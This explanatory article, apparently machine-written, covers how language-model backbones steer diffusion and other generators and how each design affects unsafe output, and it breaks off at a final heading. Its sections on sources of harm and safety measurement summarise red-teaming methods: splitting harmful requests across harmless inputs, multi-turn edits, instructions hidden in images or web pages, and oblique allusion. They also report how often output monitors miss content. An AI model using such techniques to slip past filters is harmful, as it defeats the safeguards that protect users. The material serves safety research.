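# How language models steer image, audio and video generators, and the risk of unsafe output

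## Language models, generators and unsafe output: the basic terms

Many AI systems that make pictures, sound or video from a typed request combine two kinds of model. The backbone is a language model that interprets the request and determines what to produce. The generator is the model that produces it. A backbone can recognise and decline a harmful request, which a generator alone cannot do. It can also interpret requests, including harmful ones, that a generator alone would garble. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

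### From typed words to tokens

Suppose someone types into a chatbot: "Draw a river at dawn with a crane standing in the shallows." In ChatGPT the request passes several checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first compares the request with the company's content policy, and the system declines a request that breaks the policy before the generator has anything to draw. This is an upstream refusal. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its policies, then checks the text and any uploaded photograph on their way into the generator. Once the picture exists, the same model inspects it and can block it before the user sees it, and in that role it is an output monitor. The crane passes all of this and appears on the screen. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for a successor, Images 2.6.)

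The card describes the checks but not the components between them. Those components are best documented for models whose makers have published the design.

Before a language model processes a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Training sets these numbers so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. At this point "crane" has the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or a building site. The list then passes through the model's layers, and each layer adjusts it using the tokens that came before. The adjusted list is the token's hidden state. If "river" and "dawn" appear earlier in the sentence, the hidden state of "crane" in the later layers should represent the bird rather than the machine.

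The model uses the hidden state of the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Towards the Unification of Generative and Discriminative Visual Foundation Model* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this next-token prediction as the strength of the GPT family. Hidden states also hold the model's interpretation of the request in numerical form, and engineers can pass them to a generator without the backbone producing any text.

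### How a latent diffusion model draws

A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used open image generators, is a latent diffusion model. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design to reduce computing time. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody notices, and earlier diffusion models used computing time on all of it. Training the strongest of those earlier models could take 150 to 1,000 processor-days.

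Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate pair of networks first, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent. The generator does all its drawing in that grid, and the decoder then turns the result into a full-size picture. According to figures in the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), the first version of Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which is 48 times smaller.

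To train the generator, engineers take the latent of a real picture with a caption, add random noise to it, and have the network estimate the noise they added. Sometimes the noise is slight and sometimes it drowns the picture almost completely. Training makes the squared error of the estimate as small as possible on average:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

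Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the step (which sets the noise level), $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of $\epsilon$.

A network that can do this can also generate a picture. To make the crane, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to help estimate the noise in the latent, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. The slightly cleaner latent is the input to the next step. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so careful experimenters generate several pictures for each prompt.

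The text encoder, a fairly small language model, turns the caption into numbers. Stable Diffusion's first version uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of pictures and captions so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and returns 768 numbers for each. This table is the conditioning, the input that determines what the generator depicts.

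Cross-attention is the route from the conditioning to the picture. At every position of the latent grid, a cross-attention layer computes a list of numbers, the query, from the state of the picture there. For every token of the caption it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

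$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. A position where the bird's neck is taking shape can thus draw mostly on "crane", and a position lower down on "shallows". One can plot the weights: *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on text-to-image synthesis, does so for a picture of a cat and a bird, and the weights for each word fall on the part of the picture where that animal is. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that designers place such layers at regular intervals through the network, so the text acts on the picture many times within a single step.

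In this basic design, the generator receives only a table of vectors, without the earlier messages or the reason for the request. It outputs only an estimate of noise, so it cannot refuse. The formula does not require the vectors to come from CLIP. Rombach and colleagues intended the mechanism to accept many kinds of input, and any network can steer the generator if its vectors have the right size and fall in the range the generator learned to respond to.

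Designers connect a backbone to a generator in three main ways. The backbone can write a prompt in ordinary words, which the generator treats like any other prompt, as in the tool-using systems surveyed in *MM-LLMs* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It can emit special tokens called signal tokens, and a small network called the output projector converts their hidden states into conditioning. Or the backbone and generator can share one stream that contains tokens for both words and pieces of a picture. A unified multimodal model is a system that interprets and generates both text and images.

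### What counts as unsafe

Unsafe output is generated content that breaks a stated policy. Policies differ, but nearly all cover sexual, violent and hateful imagery, and many also cover deceptive pictures, instructions for dangerous acts and misuse of a real person's likeness. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for unified models, draws its categories from company policies and earlier academic tests. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) takes a shorter list from earlier work on unsafe images. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needed categories that would fit text answers as well as pictures. OpenAI tests its products against its own rules.

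| Policy | Categories of harm | How the verdict comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Violence; sexual; hate; illicit and dangerous content; forgery and manipulation; legal rights, including likeness; disturbing | Three AI models judge each response, and the researchers average the verdicts |
| Leng and colleagues | Sexually explicit; violent; disturbing; hateful; political | An automated moderation service labels each image |
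| Peng and colleagues | Toxic content; biased opinion; physical and mental harm; unethical activities; privacy leakage; sensitive topics | An AI model judges each output twice, alone and together with the intent of the request |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Sexual; hate; violence and gore; extremism; self-harm; political; abuse; wrongdoing; other, including compromising depictions of real people | Automated grading of the whole system, safeguards included |

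Lee and colleagues count a convincing fake passport as a violation, but it fits none of Leng and colleagues' five categories. Wounds are harder to classify. For each kind of harm, Lee and colleagues listed what a model may produce as well as what it should not, to avoid penalising models for answering legitimate requests. Under their rules, a model may show an injury neutrally for medical teaching. Peng and colleagues count graphic detail of wounds as unsafe even when the user only wanted an objective description of a medical rescue.

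Peng and colleagues judge each output twice, once on its own and once for whether the model served a bad intention, because either check alone misses some unsafe outputs. "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" is harmless on its own but dangerous if the picture in the request shows high-voltage equipment, so a judge who looks only at the output would miss the danger. Checking only for a bad intention misses gore that nobody asked for.

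The automated judges seem fairly dependable. The risk scores in *UniSAFE* correlate at 0.96 with those of three human annotators, and Peng and colleagues report 94% agreement between their judge and people. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore probably comes from the rules the judges apply, and a rate from one study does not transfer to another.

### Where the harm comes from

Most experiments concern a user who wants a harmful picture and either asks for it directly or splits the request across inputs that each look harmless. Lee and colleagues built cases in which a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction together produce an unsafe picture, and others in which a series of small edits over a conversation produces one. A backbone that correctly interprets the whole request may refuse it, or may carry it out more competently.

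Leng and colleagues point out that an ambiguous or negatively phrased prompt can produce a harmful picture that the user didn't ask for. This could happen in a plain diffusion model because a request for a battlefield "without any blood" puts the word "blood" into the conditioning. A backbone that rewrites the prompt could leave the word out, but it could also add unpleasant detail to make the scene vivid.

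Instructions may also be hidden in third-party material, such as a web page or a photograph with writing in it. This risk grows with the backbone's abilities, because hidden instructions only work if the model can read and follow them. Lee and colleagues embedded harmful commands in images as pixels and tested whether models followed them, but only in tasks where the output was text. There is less evidence for image output. The "thinking" mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) uses live web search when making an image, which gives hidden instructions a way to reach the model, but the card reports no test of such instructions.

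The remaining origin is the generator's learned defaults. A request never specifies everything, and the model fills the gaps from patterns in its training data. Leng and colleagues gave five unified models ten sexual prompts that mentioned no gender and generated ten images for each prompt. One model could not produce explicit images. Among the other four, women made up 80% of the people depicted by Bagel, 63% by VILA-U, 56% by Janus and 18% by Janus Pro. Ten prompts are too few to make the exact figures reliable, and the direction of the skew varied between models, but at least two models depicted one gender far more often than the other without being prompted to. Because each model both interprets the prompt and draws the image, the experiment cannot show which function the skew comes from.

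### Attack success rate and recall

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for harmful content that end in unsafe output. If researchers send a system ten requests for harmful pictures, get ten pictures back, and a judge finds four of them unsafe, the rate is 40%. The other six may be harmless because the model toned the request down or misinterpreted it.

Now the researchers add an output monitor, and it blocks three of the four unsafe pictures. Its recall, the share of unsafe items it catches, is therefore 75%. One unsafe picture still reaches the user, so the attack success rate of the whole system falls to 10%. If the monitor also blocks two of the harmless pictures, neither number changes, because neither measures how often the monitor blocks harmless pictures.

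The share of images that are unsafe and escape a system's checks depends on both recall, which is the share of unsafe images the checks catch, and how often the system produces unsafe images. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the standard mode produced 685 violating images out of 3,112, and the checks on prompt and picture together caught 658 of them, a recall of 96.1%. Thinking mode had a lower recall of 87.5%, but it produced only 464 violating images out of 6,944. As a result, about 0.9% of all images in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode were unsafe and escaped every check.

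A low attack success rate can reflect poor comprehension, because unrecognisable outputs count as safe along with refusals. Leng and colleagues found that diffusion models often produced unrecognisable outputs when a prompt was complicated.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An argument from design starts with how a system's parts connect. For example, Stable Diffusion's denoising network returns only an estimate of noise, so we know without an experiment that it cannot refuse a request. We cannot infer from this alone how often a system built around the network will produce something harmful, because that depends on what people ask for and what the other parts do.

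Controlled experiments measure how often models produce unsafe output. In their main comparison of two versions of Stable Diffusion and five unified models, Leng and colleagues switched off all external filters to test the models themselves, so the results do not describe a commercial service with its filters running. The models differ in training data as well as in how they process language, so a gap between them does not by itself prove that the backbone caused it.

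Only developers can measure a complete commercial system layer by layer, but they also write the policy, choose the prompts and run the grader. OpenAI cautions that it designed its prompts to provoke violations, that they do not reflect ordinary use, and that automated labels may contain errors. Its percentages are a fair way to compare versions of a product on the same prompts, but they do not estimate how many harmful images the product makes in a day.

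Observing public services reveals harm that reached real people, including kinds no test designer thought of. But outside observers rarely learn how many requests a service refused, so they cannot calculate an attack success rate. They also usually cannot tell whether a given picture got through because of the backbone, the generator or a missing filter.

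## How signal tokens steer a generator

When a backbone steers a generator through signal tokens, vectors made from the tokens' hidden states replace the generator's own text encoding, and the two models never exchange a written prompt.

### The five parts

Zhang and colleagues fit 126 systems into one general design with five parts: a modality encoder, an input projector, the backbone, an output projector and a generator. Systems that only describe pictures or sound stop after the backbone. Wu, Fei and colleagues built a system with all five parts that accepts and produces text, images, audio and video (*NExT-GPT*, 2023; revised for a conference paper, 2024).

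The modality encoder turns any picture, recording or video in the request into numerical features. Typed text doesn't need one. Many systems use a different encoder for each medium, but *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) warns that separately trained encoders may represent the same thing differently. NExT-GPT instead uses ImageBind, a single encoder that maps six kinds of input into one shared embedding space.

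The input projector converts the features into vectors of the same size as token embeddings, so the backbone can process a photograph as if it were a few extra words. Engineers train the projector on captioned pictures, adjusting it until the backbone's text for each picture comes close to the caption.

The backbone processes the typed words and the projected features together. Munikoti and colleagues explain that the backbone is a language model because such models have learned a great deal from vast amounts of data and because people mostly communicate with these systems in text. If the reply calls for a picture or a sound, the output projector converts the backbone's hidden states into conditioning for the generator, which produces the content.

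Engineers usually freeze the encoder, the backbone and the generator, so training doesn't change their weights. They train the two projectors, which according to Zhang and colleagues typically hold about 2% of all the parameters. In the revised NExT-GPT, the trained share is 155 million parameters out of 12.4 billion, a little over 1%. That includes 33 million in small matrices that Wu and colleagues attached to the backbone using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged.

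Freezing the large models saves a lot of computing time and preserves whatever they could do before. A generator that could draw gore from its own text encoder's vectors can still do so when similar vectors come from a backbone. The new training only changes which requests lead to which vectors.

### Whether to generate, and what

For a single request, the backbone's work comes down to

$$(r, S) = \text{LLM}(P, F)$$

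where $P$ is the projected features of any pictures, sound or video, $F$ is the embeddings of the typed text, $r$ is the text of the reply and $S$ is the signal tokens, if there are any. (Zhang and colleagues use the letter $t$ for the reply, for a training caption and for the diffusion step. In the equations that follow, $y$ is a caption and $t$ is only the step.)

Signal tokens determine whether the system generates anything besides text, and in which medium. Engineers add them to the backbone's vocabulary, and at each step the backbone outputs whichever signal token or ordinary word has the highest probability. In NExT-GPT, an image token activates the generator Stable Diffusion, an audio token activates AudioLDM, and a video token activates Zeroscope. If the reply contains no signal token, all three stay off. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user in a bad mood asks to see something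 cheering without naming a medium, and the system responds with a video of a puppy playing in a park.

Those video tokens would be the same whether the user asked for puppies or a storm at sea. The content is in the tokens' hidden states, which depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including uploaded pictures, so the hidden states for the two requests should be quite different.

The output projector, $\Theta$, takes these hidden states and returns a table of vectors in the format the generator accepts:

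$$H = \Theta(S)$$

### Two ways to train the output projector

An untrained projector returns numbers that the generator can't use. Most of the training effort goes into bringing $H$ into the range the generator learned to respond to. The cheaper method minimises the squared distance between $H$ and the generator's own encoding of a caption:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \lVert H - \tau(y) \rVert^2$$

Engineers process each caption $y$ twice. The generator's text encoder, $\tau$, turns it into ordinary conditioning. The backbone processes the same caption followed by signal tokens, and the projector turns those tokens' hidden states into $H$. Training then adjusts the projector to bring $H$ closer to the encoder's output. This needs captions but no pictures, and the generator doesn't have to run. Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models*, could therefore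 compute all the target encodings in advance. They trained their whole system, GILL, in two days on two graphics cards.

The other method reuses the denoising error from the generator's original training, with $H$ in place of the text encoding:

$$L_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, H) \rVert^2\right]$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of it. The generator stays frozen, but its error depends on $H$, so the training program can trace the error back through the generator and adjust the projector that produced $H$. Training this way takes more data and computation, because every example needs a real picture or clip and a pass through the generator. But it tests the vectors by their effect on the output, whereas the distance loss weights every number in the text encoding equally.

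In 2023 Wu and colleagues aligned NExT-GPT's output projectors with the distance loss alone, and in 2024 they added the denoising loss. *JavisGPT* (2025), which describes a later system that generates video with matching sound, offers some evidence on whether adding it helps. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained that system's projector with the distance loss, then fine-tuned it with both losses. On a measure of how well sound and picture match in time, the system scored 0.069 after the first stage and 0.157 after both. When they skipped the first stage, it scored 0.135, and they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth to keep training stable.

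The denoising loss probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because the second stage also added about 360,000 captioned clips and more trainable weights in the backbone. Still, the result suggests that imitating a text encoder isn't enough for this kind of video. The distance loss seems to work better for still images, since GILL relied on it and produced usable pictures.

### GILL and NExT-GPT

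GILL generates only images and text. Its backbone is OPT-6.7B, an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and Koh and colleagues added eight image tokens to its vocabulary. Only the first of the eight has any part in the decision to generate. Once the backbone emits it, the program adds the other seven automatically. To teach the backbone when to emit the first token, Koh and colleagues put the image tokens at the end of every caption in their training set and minimised

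$$L_{\text{token}} = -\log p(\text{first image token} \mid y)$$

This loss is small when the backbone gives the token a high probability after the caption.

GILL can also retrieve an existing photograph instead of generating a picture, so it needs a way to choose between the two. Koh and colleagues collected people's choices between a retrieved and a generated picture for the same prompt, and trained a simple classifier to predict those choices from the image tokens' hidden states. The classifier did not do very well, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.547, compared with 0.451 for random guessing and 0.851 for people.

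NExT-GPT has separate signal tokens for each medium, and their presence in the reply is all that activates a generator. Wu and colleagues number the image tokens from 0 to 4, audio from 0 to 8 and video from 0 to 24. That would make 5, 9 and 25 tokens, but they mention 4 image tokens and 8 audio tokens in their analysis, so the true counts may be one lower.

| | GILL | NExT-GPT (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
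| Backbone | OPT-6.7B | Vicuna-7B |
| Signal tokens | 8 for images | 4 or 5 for images, 8 or 9 for audio, 24 or 25 for video |
| Output projector | One small transformer with four layers | Three small transformers, one per medium, with 31 to 32 million parameters each |
| Trained parameters | 50 million | 155 million |
| Captions for training | 3.3 million captioned images (CC3M) | CC3M, captioned stock footage (WebVid-2M) and about 46,000 captioned audio clips (AudioCaps) |
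| What starts generation | The first image token, and then a classifier that chooses between drawing and retrieving | A signal token for the medium |
| Generators | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, AudioLDM, Zeroscope |

Captions don't closely resemble the way people talk to a chatbot, so Wu and colleagues added a stage of instruction tuning, in which the system learns from examples of requests and suitable replies. They had GPT-4 wrap about 14,700 captions in various kinds of instructions. They also assembled 5,000 conversations of three to seven exchanges, in which the media change from turn to turn and some requests are only implied. GPT-4 drafted the conversations, and people reviewed them and removed unsuitable ones.

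GILL allows a fairly clean comparison of pictures made with and without a backbone, because it uses the same generator as plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one test, Koh and colleagues took stories made of five captioned pictures, had each system generate the last picture, and scored its similarity to the real one, with higher scores meaning closer. With only the last caption as input, Stable Diffusion was slightly ahead, at 0.592 against 0.581. GILL was ahead when both systems received all five captions, at 0.612 against 0.598. It reached 0.641 when it also received the four earlier pictures, which Stable Diffusion can't accept.

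A test with dialogues about a picture showed the same pattern. Stable Diffusion scored higher after one round of questions and answers, but after ten rounds GILL led by 0.645 to 0.622. Stable Diffusion stopped improving after about six rounds, perhaps because its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens.

These differences are small and the material was harmless, but they are directly relevant to whether a backbone makes unsafe output more likely. If a user spread a harmful request over a long conversation, GILL would capture more of it than plain Stable Diffusion, unless something in GILL stopped the request first.

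The projector strongly affects how closely the pictures follow the story. When Koh and colleagues replaced GILL's small transformer with a single linear layer, the similarity score on the full stories fell from 0.641 to 0.500, well below plain Stable Diffusion's 0.598. The pictures were still almost as realistic (FID, where lower is better, was 15.50 compared with 15.31 before). A weak projector can therefore make a system look safer than its backbone and generator would suggest, because the content of the request gets lost.

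Wu and colleagues compared signal tokens with written prompts by building a variant of NExT-GPT whose backbone wrote a caption for the generator. Five volunteers judged the results of both versions on 100 complicated instructions that GPT-4 wrote. They rated the signal-token version higher for both following the instructions and image quality. This is weak evidence that the tokens' hidden states convey more than a caption does, because there were so few judges and the instructions were synthetic.

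### One request from words to picture

Suppose a user tells GILL, "Draw a river at dawn with a crane standing in the shallows", and this request is 14 tokens long. The table shows the size of the data at each stage.

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the request | 14 × 4,096 |
| Hidden states of the image tokens | 8 × 4,096 |
| Query vectors inside the output projector | 77 × 512 |
| Output of the projector, $H$ | 77 × 768 |
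| Starting noise in Stable Diffusion | 64 × 64 × 4 |
| Finished picture | 512 × 512 × 3 |

Each of the 14 embeddings has 4,096 numbers. If the user had attached a photograph of the river, the encoder and input projector would have added four more vectors of the same length. If the first image token is the most probable token after the last word, the program adds the other seven. The backbone computes a hidden state for each of the eight, using the request and any earlier image tokens. These hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, together represent a wading bird in shallow water at dawn.

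Stable Diffusion needs 77 vectors, so the projector has to turn the eight hidden states into 77 vectors. It has 77 query vectors, one for each position in the conditioning. Koh and colleagues fixed these at the end of training, so they are the same for every request. Each query uses attention to collect the information for its position from the hidden states. This is difficult because the text encoder's output has the row for "crane" wherever the word was in the caption, and the projector has to reproduce that kind of arrangement from eight vectors that aren't in word order.

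The generator then works as it would with any prompt, except that it uses the 77 rows of $H$ in place of a text encoding. On the graphics card that Koh and colleagues used, generating a picture took 3.5 seconds on average.

### Are a few fixed tokens enough?

NExT-GPT's signal tokens may be too few to express what people ask for. Four or five image tokens can't have a separate meaning for every possible picture, and the set is fixed once training ends.

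A small set of signal tokens can convey many different requests because the content is in the tokens' hidden states rather than their identities. GILL's eight hidden states contain 32,768 numbers, all of which can vary from one request to the next. A token's identity only determines which of a few media to generate, so a handful of tokens is enough.

A weaker version of the objection is based on the fact that the number of tokens fixes the number of hidden states. Koh and colleagues tested this by training GILL with different numbers of image tokens. On the story test, similarity was 0.631 with one token, 0.642 with four and 0.641 with eight, so one token did nearly as well as eight and there was no gain beyond four. Wu and colleagues found that video needs more tokens than images or sound, and they suggest that larger training sets or stronger generators could make additional tokens useful.

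The training target may impose a tighter limit. The distance loss compares $H$ with the text encoder's version of a caption. If that encoding omits a detail, such as when a sound should begin, the loss is the same whether or not $H$ includes it, however many tokens there are. In JavisGPT, Liu and colleagues treat the text condition as a coarse description of the event and give the generator a second set of vectors for where and when things happen. They produce both sets with learned queries instead of emitted signal tokens. NExT-GPT scored only 0.038 on their synchrony measure, but they attribute this to its separate sound and video generators having no way to coordinate, which more tokens wouldn't fix.

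### The distance loss in numbers

The distance loss is easy to compute by hand if the conditioning is a single vector of two numbers. Suppose the text encoder turns the caption "a crane wading in a river" into $\tau(y) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$, and a partly trained projector returns $H = (0.5,\ 0.6)$. Then

$$L_{\text{dist}} = (0.5 - 0.8)^2 + (0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$$

Suppose also that the encoding of "a crane on a building site" is $(0.2,\ 0.9)$. The squared distance from $H$ to that vector is $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. The projector's output is currently closer to the machine's encoding than to the bird's, so the generator might well draw the machine.

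To reduce the loss, training moves $H$ against the gradient, which is $2(H - \tau(y)) = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$. With a step size of 0.25, the new output is

$$H = (0.5,\ 0.6) - 0.25 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.65,\ 0.40)$$

The loss falls to $0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625$, a quarter of its previous value. The squared distance to the building-site crane rises to about 0.45, so $H$ is now much closer to the bird. In a real system, training moves $H$ only by changing the projector's weights, so a correction for one caption slightly alters the output for all the others, and the projector needs a great many captions before it works well on new ones.

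### What the training leaves out

If the caption describes a stabbing, the target is the encoding of a stabbing, and the loss still falls as $H$ approaches it. The denoising loss behaves the same way when the training picture shows a stabbing. Neither loss has a term for whether the picture should exist, so a projector that returned the vectors for a harmless substitute would increase both losses.

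Declining to generate doesn't lower any of the losses either, and it raises the token loss. In GILL's training set, the image tokens follow every caption. If the backbone gives the first image token a probability of 0.9, the token loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. A backbone that assigned it a low probability after violent captions would therefore have a higher loss on each of them. NExT-GPT's 2024 version has the same kind of loss for its signal tokens.

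This pressure is limited because GILL's backbone is frozen. Training can make the image tokens more likely only by adjusting their embeddings, so any tendency to refuse in words would remain in the backbone's weights. OPT-6.7B, the backbone, probably had little such tendency. Koh and colleagues suggest, as a possible future improvement, using backbones trained with instruction tuning or human feedback, the usual ways of teaching a model to refuse. They did not test harmful prompts, and they caution that GILL shares the risks of its image generator, such as producing false images of real people.

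NExT-GPT's instruction tuning, which also changed its backbone slightly, was meant to make it produce the right medium at the right moment. Wu and colleagues removed inappropriate conversations from the data. Even if these included harmful requests, deleting them would not teach the system to refuse, which takes examples of harmful requests followed by refusals.

A reply without signal tokens never activates a generator, so engineers could add harmful requests to the instruction data and pair each with a written refusal that contains no signal token. Zhang and colleagues describe a stage after instruction tuning in which a model learns from people's feedback on its replies, and that stage could serve the same purpose. Either method would teach the backbone when to leave the generator off, without requiring changes to the projector's losses.

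A system may produce no picture because it misread its input, so a missing picture is not evidence that anyone set the system up to withhold it. Liu and colleagues had five volunteers assess NExT-GPT, JavisGPT and a third system on 100 conversations about video with sound, and found that NExT-GPT frequently refused to respond or produced noise. In one example, the user wanted a video related to gunfire in a video game. JavisGPT made one, but NExT-GPT misidentified the source of the sound as an exploding flower and generated no video.

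## Other ways to connect the two models, and where each can refuse

GILL and NExT-GPT pass instructions through signal tokens, but many later systems connect the two models differently. The type of connection affects safety because it determines whether the backbone can decline before the generator starts and whether anyone can read the instruction the generator receives.

### A written prompt

In the simplest connection, the backbone writes a prompt in ordinary words for a separate image tool. *Beyond Text Conditioning* (2026), which compares designs for video generators, covers a version in which a multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text) rewrites or expands the user's prompt, and an ordinary diffusion model works from the new prompt. The drawback is that the backbone can pass on only what fits into words. If a user uploads a photograph of a river and asks for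 a crane in it, the backbone can describe the bank but can't pass on its exact shape.

The generator receives what the backbone works out, as long as the backbone writes it down. *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (Pan, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the national flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located. If the backbone writes "the flag of the United States", the generator doesn't need to work out which country the park is in. In the paper's results for a test of visual common sense, DALL-E 3 scored 40.2 with rewritten prompts, while four other generators scored 24.5 to 26.2 with the original prompts. The rewriting may not explain the whole gap, because DALL-E 3 may also be a better generator.

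Refusing is straightforward in this design. The backbone produces text whether it writes a prompt or refuses, so what it learned about refusing in conversation should apply with little change. A text filter can also check the finished prompt. But if the backbone complies with an unsafe request, it may give the generator clearer instructions than the user did.

### Learned queries

Pan and colleagues wanted to attach a generator to a multimodal language model without changing the language model at all. Their system, MetaQuery, uses learned queries, which are vectors that the program inserts after the user's request. The backbone never chooses to emit them. It processes them as if they were extra tokens, and in each layer they collect information from the request through attention. A connector, which does the job of an output projector, then turns their hidden states into conditioning:

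$$H = \Theta(\text{LLM}([F; Q])_Q)$$

Here $F$ is the embeddings of the request, $Q$ is the queries, and the subscript means the system keeps only the hidden states at the queries' positions. $H$ replaces the generator's own text conditioning. Pan and colleagues trained the queries and the connector with the denoising loss on 25 million captioned images, without the distance loss that GILL relied on. In the final models they also trained the generator, but the backbone stayed frozen throughout.

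In a small test version, 64 learned queries scored 0.56 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects in the prompt. Random queries scored 0.35, so the training matters. The hidden states of the request's own tokens scored 0.55. On DPG-Bench, which has denser prompts, 64 queries scored 75.4 and the request's own hidden states scored 78.4. It took 512 queries to match them. Koh and colleagues had found no gain beyond four image tokens in GILL. Extra capacity may not have helped because their target was the output of an old text encoder with room for 77 tokens.

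Queries have a clearer advantage when a request requires reasoning. Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of conditioning in a larger model and found almost no difference in image quality. But on WISE, a test of world knowledge, the version with queries scored 0.55, while the one with the request's own hidden states scored 0.48. They argue that using only the request's hidden states reduces the language model to a text encoder, whereas queries let it reason through the question. The same ability would help a user get an image of a harmful scene by alluding to it without naming it.

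Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, also use learned queries, but their system draws in two stages. One diffusion model generates CLIP features, a set of 64 vectors that summarise what is in a picture, and another turns the features into pixels. They compared two ways to train the first stage. When they trained it to minimise the squared distance between its output and the features of the real picture, the system drew almost the same picture every time it received the same prompt.

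A one-number example shows the cause. Suppose two pictures fit the caption "a crane" equally well, one with the bird facing right and a feature of $1$, the other with it facing left and a feature of $-1$. The total squared error of an output $x$ is

$$(x-1)^2 + (x+1)^2 = 2x^2 + 2$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The loss therefore favours a single compromise that matches neither picture. Chen and colleagues got better results with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It mixes random noise $X_0$ with the real features $X_1$, and trains the network to estimate the direction from one to the other:

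$$X_t = tX_1 + (1-t)X_0, \qquad V = X_1 - X_0$$

Different starting noise now leads to different pictures, some with the crane facing left and some with it facing right.

### A language model as the text encoder

Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the basic design of Stable Diffusion but replaces the small CLIP encoder with a large multimodal language model, which stays frozen. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the language model is Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, and the generator has 20 billion.

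The program puts the user's request into a template. The template starts with an instruction to describe the image's colours, shapes, textures and layout, followed by the user's words, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Qwen2.5-VL computes hidden states for this text but writes no reply, and the hidden states from its last layer become the conditioning. Each token contributes 3,584 numbers, compared with 768 from Stable Diffusion's encoder. The generator processes these vectors and the picture's latent together in the same attention layers.

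The Qwen team chose a multimodal model over a text-only one partly because it had already learned to represent words and pictures in a common space, and partly because it can take as input a photograph that the user wants to edit. The program sends that photograph to both Qwen2.5-VL, which captures its meaning, and the image encoder, which captures its exact appearance.

In this design the language model interprets the request but doesn't decide whether to carry it out. The connection treats a request for a river at dawn and a request for a beheading the same way. The language model turns each into a table of vectors, and the generator starts work on it.

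### Words and pictures in one network

Other designs have no separate generator to instruct. Janus Pro writes a picture in the way a language model writes a sentence, one token after another. For that, a picture has to become a list of tokens from a fixed set. An encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a vector $z$, and the program replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook $\mathcal{C}$:

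$$z^q = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert z - c \rVert_2$$

*NExT-OMNI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that uses the same kind of codebook. Its encoder shrinks each side of a 256 by 256 pixel picture by a factor of 16, producing a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. To generate a picture, a model predicts a full grid of tokens, and a decoder converts them to pixels.

Janus Pro has separate encoders for the pictures it reads and the pictures it draws, which Peng and colleagues describe as a way to reduce conflict between the two tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that models of this kind follow the prompt well but leave visual artefacts, while diffusion models usually produce clean pictures that may not match the prompt. In a safety test, a mismatch with the prompt is more likely than an artefact to be mistaken for caution.

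Bagel writes text one word at a time but generates a whole picture by diffusion, which removes noise. Both happen inside one network, so the unfinished picture can use the conversation in every layer. A related system, LMFusion, does this without retraining the language model. As Pan and colleagues describe it, a second set of weights for pictures runs in parallel with a frozen language model, and the two exchange information as the picture takes shape.

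Most unified models retrain the language model, which can also change how it behaves in conversation. Peng and colleagues list Bagel's starting model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, and Janus Pro's as a DeepSeek base model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant. Retraining could therefore weaken the refusals Bagel started with, while Janus Pro had few or none to begin with.

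### Which designs are in use in 2026

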